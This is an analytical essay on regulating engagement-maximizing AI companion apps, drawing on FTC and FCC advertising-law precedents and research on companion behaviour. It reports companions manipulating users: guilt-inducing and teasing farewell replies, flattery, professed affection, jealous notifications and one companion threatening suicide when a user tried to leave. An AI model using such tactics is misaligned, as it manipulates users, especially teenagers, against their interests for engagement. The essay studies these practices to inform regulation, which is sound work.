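# Regulating engagement-maximizing AI companions with precedents from advertising law

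## AI companions, how they earn money and the advertising law that might apply

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Users treat these chatbots as friends, romantic partners, mentors or characters in a running story. Many operators, the companies that offer companions, earn more when people talk to their companions longer or more often. Because of that incentive, legislators and regulators have looked for precedents in several areas, including the law of manipulative advertising.

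In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, opened a study of the AI companion industry. According to the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, an AI companion "simulates human-like communication and interpersonal relationships", usually has a persona that the user can customise, and communicates "like a friend or trusted confidant". The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* formally defines the term much more broadly, as any program that runs on generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. Read literally, this definition includes homework tutors. The FTC sent the order to Character Technologies, which runs the character-chat app Character.AI, and to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta,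 OpenAI, Snap and xAI, whose chatbots mostly serve other purposes.

The reason for the breadth is that some people form the same kind of attachment to a general chatbot as others do to an app that exists only to simulate a relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audits five widely used companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu) and notes that HiWaifu's store listing offers a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with an AI, and six of them had chosen ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. One of those six relationships began when the chatbot finished an essay and thanked "my human partner" at the end.

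Defining AI companions by their marketing misses part of the problem, while a definition based on capability covers nearly every chatbot. Operators also dispute the label. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, maintains that it is a role-play app and that role-play is different from companionship, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. Operators have an obvious motive to make that argument when the word "companion" carries legal duties.

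Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one regularly and 33% did so for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romance. The 33% is the better guide to attachment, since teenagers may try a companion without becoming attached to it. Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, puts its average use at 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. It is hard to judge the heaviest users' time from an average, so the FTC demanded the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of daily minutes from each company.

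### Where the money comes from

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes engagement as "directly tied to platform revenue". The strength of this tie depends on the source of the revenue.

Few operators publish accounts, but the Chinese AI company MiniMax broke down the revenue of its character-chat app Talkie (Xingye in China) in a draft document for its Hong Kong listing.

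| Talkie/Xingye revenue, US$ million (MiniMax) | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | none | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Subscriptions | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| In-app purchases | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Of the ways companion apps earn money, advertising rewards use most directly. MiniMax records advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, so it earns more from users who stay longer. The placement of advertisements determines which kind of use earns the most. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time a user opens a chat, so ten short chats earn more than one long one.

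With a subscription, the user pays the same fee for ten minutes a month or ten hours a day, and heavy users cost more to serve. The operator wants subscribers to renew, and habit and attachment both make that more likely. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to leave the companion app Kindroid but could not stick to the decision because the animated characters seemed so lifelike. Heavy use can also lead to new subscriptions, because if the free version has a daily limit, the users who reach it are the most likely to pay.

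In-app purchases fall somewhere between the two. All five apps in the audit sell a virtual currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. Linky, the most game-like of the five, also sells random draws of collectible cards. Each visit is another chance to sell, and leftover currency gives users a small reason to come back. These sales can be large for a small company. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Linky's developers took $700,000 in one month through the Apple and Google stores, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. The same article reports almost 500 companion apps in those stores.

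Operators do not always want more chat time, because every reply costs money to generate. Computing for live replies made up 93% of MiniMax's cost of sales in the first nine months of 2025, and its consumer products as a group kept less than five cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs. Character.AI has running costs of millions of dollars a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes how the company tightened the limits on free users in 2026 while adding many advertisements. A company that maximized only chat time would not ration it. Operators want use that covers its cost, and a regulator who alleges more than that needs the operator's own documents. The FTC asked for them, including any analysis that links revenue to measurements of use.

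General chatbots are moving the same way. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" and said that it tends to "misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). The company has since changed course. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that since February 2026 it has shown advertisements to adults on its free and cheapest plans, first in the United States and by August in several other countries. It matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to advertisements. It labels them, keeps them visually apart from the answers, and does not place them near conversations about mental health. Companion apps are a harder case because the seller can be the character itself.

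### How engagement gets into the conversation

An operator can build the pursuit of longer use into a companion at several points, and each leaves different evidence behind.

The system prompt is the easiest of these to read. It is text that the operator's software places before the conversation, and the user normally never sees it. It sets the character's name, manner and aims. An operator could use it to require that every reply end with a question. Chen and Hiniker's participants reported companions that followed everything they said with another question, though a transcript alone cannot show whether an instruction or the model's training caused this. The prompt would help settle that, and the FTC demanded the prompts and other settings behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group. Sometimes a user, rather than the operator, writes the character. Another user had based one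 participant's companion on a figure in a novel, and that companion threatened suicide when the participant tried to leave.

Memory is less obviously suspicious. The software stores details from earlier conversations and later feeds the relevant ones back to the model, so the companion can ask about an exam or remember a birthday. Users like this, and a companion without it would be a poor one. Memory also deepens the bond. A participant who at first saw her companion as a tool said she grew fond of it as it adapted to her. An operator could use the same stored details to infer when someone is lonely and what appeal is likely to work.

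AI companions use notifications to reach users outside the app. When one participant visited her human boyfriend, her companion sent messages to her phone asking why she was with someone else. Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for switching on notifications, and three of the five audited apps reward users for their first visit each day. The FTC's order defines a companion's "output" to include messages sent outside the app to bring the user back.

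Training is the least visible way to make a companion more engaging. Developers adjust a language model by scoring its replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores can come from users' ratings, or from records of whether users wrote back or returned the next day. Users tend to rate agreement highly, which is one cause of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree regardless of accuracy or the user's interest. Scores based on retention reward replies that keep users talking or bring them back. If sounding hurt when users say "goodnight" keeps them talking for another ten minutes, this training will make such replies more common, even if no employee asked for them. A regulator would then find no incriminating memo and would have to ask what the company measured and rewarded.

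AI companions could also earn money from advertising. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust the answers of a model that its developer had tuned to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI replies that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. American consumer law gives public promises like this some force.

### Who polices what

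Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It applies to most businesses, even where there is no advertisement. Broadly, deception means misleading reasonable consumers about something material, and unfairness concerns substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) quotes FTC Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that chatbots are "products like any other" under these laws. The agency's interest has since widened, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a further investigation in September 2026.

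Some of the most attractive precedents for regulating AI companions are policies of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations. These policies had force because broadcasters need the FCC to renew their licences. Companion apps reach their users over the internet and need no licence. Lawmakers can borrow wording from the FCC's old rules for a new law, but the FCC cannot simply apply those rules to Replika.

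States have consumer-protection statutes, many modelled on Section 5, and their attorneys general have acted faster than the federal government. In 2025, Texas began investigating whether Character.AI had misled children through deceptive marketing. That August, 44 attorneys general warned 13 technology companies by letter that they would be held accountable for harm to children. Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their cases on the complaint and lawmakers to use it to decide what to target. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears that inconsistent state laws will burden companies without protecting children.

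The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits all of these laws. Courts protect commercial speech, such as advertising, less than other speech, and let governments ban misleading advertising. A rule against a companion's sales pitch is therefore easier to defend in court than a rule against its expressions of sadness.

### Why advertising law

Most consumer law assumes that people can look after themselves once they have the facts. Advertising law has some well-known exceptions for audiences who may not recognise an attempt to influence them or may be unable to resist it. Viewers cannot weigh a message that flashes past too quickly to notice, and small children may not understand that a cartoon hero who recommends a cereal is selling something. An AI companion raises both concerns, because its user cannot see the instructions behind a reply and may love the companion that gives it.

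The FTC has already dealt with affection as a sales technique. Some dating platforms sent people teasers such as "someone likes you" to draw them back or sell them a subscription. Match Group, which used the practice, is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation, as Chen and Hiniker recount. Advertising lawyers have also noticed the connection between AI companions and advertising law. When the FTC opened its companion study, *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explained to advertisers what the study might mean for them.

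In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. *The Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny" and Congress cut back its powers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites the episode as a caution about AI. Advertising law also fits companions poorly because it was written for advertisements, and a companion isn't selling anything for most of the time it holds someone's attention.

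### A goodnight message

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old talks to the same AI companion every evening. When the teenager says goodnight one night, the companion replies that it will be lonely and that it has something to reveal. The next day it offers to sell the teenager a new outfit for its avatar "so we can stay close".

Much of this hypothetical resembles what companion apps already do. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, the reply began "Wait, please don't go!" This was a single message in a short test, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. Replika places the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar responds warmly when the user buys something for it. In the hypothetical, the character also makes the offer.

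On the first night, the companion's plea keeps a teenager awake but mentions no product or price. The next day, the companion, which the teenager trusts, makes an ordinary sale of an outfit. A lawyer could treat the two messages as one scheme, with the first preparing the teenager for the second, but would have to prove the connection. The operator may have scripted both messages, or a model may have generated the plea because training rewarded long sessions, while a separate sales system chose the outfit.

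Protections also depend on the user's age. Federal limits on advertising in children's television cover programmes for viewers aged 12 and under, and the FTC's order to the chatbot companies also counts only people under 13 as children. A 15-year-old is too old for those protections. OpenAI sets a higher threshold and withholds advertisements from users it believes are under 18.

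## Establishing which engagement practices cause harm

A regulator that wants to forbid the plea in the goodnight example has to show that companions send such messages, that the messages keep users talking, and that this harms users. The last point is necessary for a finding of unfairness under Section 5, which requires substantial injury. Researchers have good evidence about how companions reply to users and how long users then stay. They have less evidence of injury, which the main experiments on farewells did not measure.

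### Replies to a goodbye

Chatbots' emotional replies to a user's farewell are the best-documented practice. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could just close the app. In three sets of chat logs, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Software can therefore often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

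The team then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. The paper calls these "real farewells", which is misleading because OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". The replies did come from the live apps. Two readers found emotional pressure to stay in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's overall figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps.

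Each test used a new account or a fresh conversation, so the pressure appeared within minutes of first contact. The audit can't show how an app treats someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. A regulator could cite the result for Flourish against an operator who argues that every lifelike companion must plead with departing users.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then chose a farewell from a short list, and the software answered with one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

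| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the app audit | Average time people stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | n/a | 16 seconds |
| Teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint (the character grabs the user's arm) | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
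| Claim that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% | not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60 with the teaser. The teaser added 82 seconds to the conversation, and the claim of hurt added 26.

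The researchers also asked participants how curious, angry or guilty the reply had made them feel, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the teaser worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not help explain the effects. Participants reported these feelings afterwards, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the measured times.

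A ban on messages that "make users feel guilty" would rely on an emotion that had no detectable effect in this study, although guilt may require more than 15 minutes with a chatbot. A rule about what a message contains and when the companion sends it would be easier to support. Politeness may matter more than guilt. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered courteously. One participant kept reassuring the chatbot even after insisting on leaving.

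In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. This counts against the defence that people stay because they are enjoying themselves.

An operator might also reply that pushy companions will lose customers, but the last experiment supports this only for some tactics. In it, 1,137 people saw a farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated whether they would consider giving the app up. Average scores out of 100 were 74 for physical restraint, 70 for "I need you" and 46 for a neutral goodbye. The teaser scored 43, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A regulator who waits for complaints will probably hear about clingy companions and miss the teaser, which holds people longest.

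None of these experiments measured whether anyone was worse off. An extra 82 seconds is a very small loss for most adults. A regulator would need evidence about repetition, lost sleep or dependence to argue for a substantial injury. De Freitas and colleagues leave long-term effects and effects on adolescents to future research, so their experiments provide little evidence about the 15-year-old in the goodnight example.

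### Flattery

The research on sycophancy comes closer to measuring harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their conduct in 51% of cases on average.

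The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set either to endorse their conduct or to disapprove of it. People who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

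People rated the flattering version's answers 9% to 15% better and said they were 13% more likely to return to it for similar questions. Training a model on ratings or return visits would therefore reward flattery.

A regulator can rely on this evidence only so far. Participants said they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap between the flattering and disapproving chatbots may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler, rather than from flattery. The experiments also tested general chatbots, not companions. Even if companions have the same effect, much of the injury falls on the friend or relative who never gets an apology, and consumer law mainly protects the product's user.

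Two of the experiments also tested possible remedies. In one, a warm, human-like style had no detectable effect on participants' judgement of the conflict, so making a chatbot sound more like a machine is unlikely to help. In the other, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. A law that only requires companions to disclose that they are AI would probably not prevent this harm.

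### Claims of feeling

A companion that professes affection can build attachment over weeks without sending any single message that looks like a trick. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern of activity inside a language model associated with seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts to create five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and intimate. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed lived experience and revealed more about their supposed selves over time.

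The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Attachment grew, however. People who talked to warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The paper describes this as "wanting" something while "liking" it less, a pattern psychologists also study in addiction.

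Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health, but a lack of benefit is not a harm. Sadness at parting is closer to a harm, though people also feel sad when they part from good friends. Kirk and colleagues respond that the sense of being understood should deepen in a healthy friendship, whereas in their trial it declined, and fastest with the warm versions.

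In the trial, attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, so a ban on extravagant declarations of love would miss the setting that produces the most attachment. The trial also changed humour, emotion, self-disclosure and claims of experience together, so it cannot show whether removing "I missed you" alone would make a difference. The paper also reports that the style as a whole is becoming more common. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

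### Do companions make people lonelier?

Companions also comfort people, and some of the evidence is experimental. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They were about 7.6 points less lonely after a conversation than before it, from a starting average of 36.6. They had also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. The drop after each conversation shrank over the week.

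*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews this and related work. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a separate study, daily texting with another person helped more than daily texting with a companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. College students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without the app.

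This relief is real, and a law that drove companions off the market would take it away. But most of these studies measured people minutes or days after they talked to a companion, and legislators worry about effects over months.

Surveys look at ordinary use, but they have trouble establishing cause. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey from November of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. AI friends may make young people lonely, lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend, or something else may cause both. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

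Other answers in the survey make the alternative explanations plausible. Six in ten respondents often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so loneliness can drive people to their phones. Young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship that Gallup asked about. Someone in that position could easily be both lonelier and more willing to confide in a chatbot. If a regulator offered this survey as proof of injury, an operator's lawyer could easily rebut it.

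Following the same people over time helps somewhat in establishing harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this sustained use was associated with lower well-being, even after controlling for initial well-being. Initial use had no direct link to later well-being. Sustained users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association between sustained use and lower well-being.

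The pattern fits the idea that companions crowd out human company, but the association is small. Initial intensity one standard deviation higher was associated, through sustained use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with other people simultaneously, so someone who lost friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would look the same in the data as someone whose companion displaced those friends. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey, which makes the result less certain.

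Evidence from social media posts is similarly mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Yuan et al., 2026) found that users described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations. It also compared posts over time, without random assignment, and found that companion users expressed several kinds of distress more often.

Random assignment is the usual solution to this problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ordinary chatbot use, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence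 on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive and harmful use.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. This is the result a regulator would most like to cite, but it is a correlation, because the trial randomized voice and topic while participants decided how long to talk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's preregistered questions, which are also about voice and topic. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but it cannot adjust for a bad month that made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

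The study's randomized comparisons give less support to the claim that engaging design causes harm. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the more emotional design did prolong use. Yet when Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent equal time, the engaging-voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages faded among heavier users. Talking about personal matters, the task closest to companion use, made participants slightly lonelier but less dependent than choosing their own topics did.

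A regulator therefore can't assume that every practice that lengthens use causes harm. The trial also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the authors concede that holidays or the season could explain the decline. Participants used the chatbot for an average of about five minutes a day, compared with a reported 80 on Character.AI, and 72% had never used a companion app. Four of the authors worked at OpenAI, whose product they were testing.

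Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people, such as the harm alleged in lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The larger problem for a rule about a specific practice is that none of these loneliness studies isolates one. They compare more use with less, or one style of chatbot with another. They can show that dependence is a serious enough risk to justify attention, but not that a teaser or a plea at bedtime causes it.

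### The evidence for each practice

The experiments above did not test two practices that companion apps use. One is paid intimacy, the sale of affection or closeness through subscriptions, gifts and virtual currency. The other is the return prompt, a notification or reward that brings the user back. The audit by Rauh and colleagues and the interviews by Chen and Hiniker show that both exist.

| Practice | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that it prolongs use | Evidence that it harms |
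|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt at parting | Strong. De Freitas and colleagues found complaints about leaving too soon in 34% of manipulative replies and claims of hurt in 21%. | Strong for a single session. People stayed 42 to 43 seconds, against 16 after a polite goodbye. | Not measured. Claims of hurt made people more inclined to quit the app. |
| Teasers | Strong. They made up 15.5% of manipulative replies in the same audit. | Strong for a single session. People stayed 98 seconds, against 16. | Not measured. Expected enjoyment did not rise. |
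| Flattery | Strong for general chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found 49% more endorsement than from humans. | Indirect. People rated themselves 13% more likely to return. | Moderate. People became surer they were right and less willing to apologise, compared with people who met disapproval. |
| Claims of feeling | Moderate. Kirk and colleagues found a rising trend in relationship-seeking style as a whole. | Indirect. People became more inclined to seek AI companionship. | Suggestive. Sadness at parting grew and health did not improve, but the trial did not isolate claims of feeling. |
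| Paid intimacy | Moderate. All five audited apps sell virtual currency, and Replika's avatar responds warmly to purchases. | Not tested in these studies. | Not tested in these studies. |
| Return prompts | Moderate. Three of the five audited apps reward daily visits, and one interviewee received jealous messages. | Not tested in these studies. | Not tested in these studies. |

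## Banning a hidden technique, as the subliminal advertising rules did

Researchers have little direct evidence that particular companion practices cause injury, so a regulator may want a precedent that did not depend on such evidence. The rules against subliminal advertising, which is too brief or faint for people to perceive consciously, are the clearest example. Broadcasters and governments banned it without showing that it worked or that it hurt anyone.

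### How the bans arose

On September 12, 1957, the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference to launch the Subliminal Projection Company. According to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, he described a six-week test in a New Jersey cinema, where a projector had flashed slogans for Coca-Cola and popcorn on the screen every five seconds, for 1/3,000 of a second each time. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* recounts his claim that sales rose 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola.

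Vicary's test had no control group, he never published it in a journal, and researchers who tried to repeat the result failed. In 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that the data were "too small to be meaningful", according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* Later writers have treated the whole test as a fabrication.

Broadcasters and officials acted without waiting for better data. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that the FTC was already asking whether the method was improper in itself and whether particular hidden messages made false claims. Vicary told the magazine that he welcomed reasonable regulation so that everyone would know "the rules of the road".

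The strongest early restriction on subliminal advertising was voluntary. According to Silverglate's *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (1990), the Television Code of the National Association of Broadcasters prohibited transmitting information below the threshold of conscious perception from 1958, and the major networks followed it. Bills in Congress in 1958 and 1959 died in committee, as did a 1984 California bill aimed at anyone who knowingly sent hidden messages to the public without disclosing them. By then, the broadcasters had abandoned their code after an antitrust case over its limits on advertising.

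Around Christmas 1973, several television stations ran a commercial for the children's game Hūsker Dū with the words "Get it" superimposed too faintly or briefly for viewers to notice. People complained to the FCC and the FTC. According to Schiller's 1982–83 law review note, *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, the company blamed an "exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house and withdrew the commercial. The FCC responded in January 1974 with a public notice to broadcasters.

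### What the FCC's notice requires

The FCC's notice covers attempts to convey information "below the threshold level of normal awareness". The FCC called this "inconsistent with the obligations of a licensee" and declared that "broadcasts employing such techniques are contrary to the public interest". It added that "whether effective or not such broadcasts are intended to be deceptive".

That last sentence is the most useful for a legislator because it makes the attempt itself objectionable, so nobody has to prove that a viewer felt, believed or bought anything. The FCC kept to this position, and its manual for viewers and listeners, *Public and Broadcasting* (2008), repeats it almost word for word.

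The notice is a policy statement, not a binding rule with its own penalties. The FCC can consider it when handling a complaint or renewing a licence. For decades the federal regulations contained a section headed "Subliminal perception", but the FCC used it only to cite the notice and a later information bulletin.

In August 2025 the FCC moved to delete that section, along with a long list of similar references. It explained in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) that "repeal of these rules will not eliminate the policies at issue". According to an FCC statement, one commissioner opposed using the same fast procedure for substantive rules but agreed to this deletion because the entries were only explanatory. *Delete, Delete, Delete; Removal of Obsolete Regulations* (2025) set the deletion to take effect that October unless the agency received serious objections. The ban may therefore no longer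 appear in the regulations, although the policy survives.

The notice is also narrow. As Silverglate explains, the FCC can act only against broadcasters, and only if the station knew about the hidden message. Advertisers are the responsibility of the FTC, which has to prove ordinary deception or unfairness. A similar knowledge requirement would seriously weaken a rule for companions, because a model can learn to send users pleading messages without anyone at the company knowing.

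Other bans bind different businesses and use different words.

| Ban | Who must comply | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| British broadcasting law, since the 1960s (now the Communications Act 2003) | Licensed television and radio services | No influencing of minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred" |
| US alcohol advertising regulations, 1984 | Advertisers of wine, spirits and malt beverages | No messages through brief images or sounds that "cannot be perceived at a normal level of awareness" |
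| EU audiovisual law, since 1989 (now the Audiovisual Media Services Directive) | Television and on-demand services, and video-sharing platforms for some advertisements | Commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques" |

The ban on subliminal alcohol advertising is the closest American federal law comes to the ban many people think the FCC has. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms adopted it after hearings in 1981, as a regulation that binds advertisers. But it covers only one industry and, like the FCC's notice, depends on what people can perceive. The British wording is broader, because someone can be aware of a message without being "fully aware" of what it is doing.

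### The enforcement record

The best-known American case was a television commercial that the Republican National Committee ran in 2000, attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan. When someone slowed the recording down, the word "RATS" appeared for an instant before the rest of "bureaucrats". The commercial ran more than 4,000 times in 33 markets, according to a site hosted by the University of Michigan. Its maker denied any hidden intention.

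Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, asked the FCC to investigate. George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, replied, "One frame out of 900 hardly in my judgment makes a conspiracy," according to CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC*. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* reported that the FCC wrote to 217 television stations, asking whether their executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had broadcast it. The FCC penalised no station. Its Enforcement Bureau answered the senators by letter on March 9, 2001, according to an FCC daily digest (2001).

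In the late 1970s the FCC made an emergency exception to let a Midwestern station use the technique, according to Time magazine. The station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, broadcast a hidden message urging a murderer to "contact the chief" of police. Schiller records that this failed.

None of these episodes led to a fine or the loss of a station's licence. The Michigan site claims that the FCC will revoke the licence of a company caught using subliminal messages, but gives no example. Few people seem to complain, either. The Black Vault's *Subliminal Advertising Complaints* published all the complaints the FCC had received from January 2015 to mid-January 2017, and they filled 12 pages.

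This record is hard to interpret because broadcasters may have obeyed the policy, never wanted to use the technique, or used it without anyone noticing. The networks had rejected subliminal messages 16 years before the FCC's notice, which suggests that the notice mostly confirmed what large broadcasters were already doing. The record therefore doesn't prove that a ban changes the behaviour of companies with a strong reason to resist.

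Private lawsuits also failed, but for a different reason. The families of two young men who shot themselves in 1985 sued the band Judas Priest, alleging that a song contained the hidden words "do it". A Nevada judge held that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages but ruled for the band, finding that the research did not establish that such messages "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude". People who sue for damages have to prove that the hidden message had an effect, while the FCC's wording lets a regulator act without that proof.

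### What subliminal messages can do

Early broadcast tests gave Vicary little support. The BBC showed a hidden news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived the message and only 20 got it right, according to testimony that Schiller cites. In 1958 Canadian television told viewers to telephone in a message it flashed 352 times in half an hour, but calls did not increase. When later invited to guess the message, many viewers reported feeling hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary's popcorn claim.

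Subliminal influence is still possible under favourable conditions. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) gave Dutch students what seemed to be a visual task on a screen. Some students were repeatedly shown the brand name Lipton Ice for 23 milliseconds at a time, and the others a meaningless string of letters. They then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. The hidden name made thirsty students more likely to choose Lipton Ice but had little effect on the rest. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they used a salty sweet to make some participants thirsty.

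These participants were looking straight at the screen, already wanted a drink and made their choice almost at once. A television advertiser can rarely count on any of these conditions. In a follow-up, Verwijmeren and colleagues (2011) found that the hidden name could make thirsty people choose a brand they did not usually drink, but did not make them more likely to choose the brand they already bought out of habit.

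An earlier meta-analysis by Trappey (1996) combined 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice. The average correlation was about 0.06, so exposure explained less than half of one percent of the variation in people's choices. The analysis predates the Lipton experiments and cannot rule out stronger effects in people who are already thirsty, but it counts against Vicary's claim that a flashed slogan can influence a whole audience.

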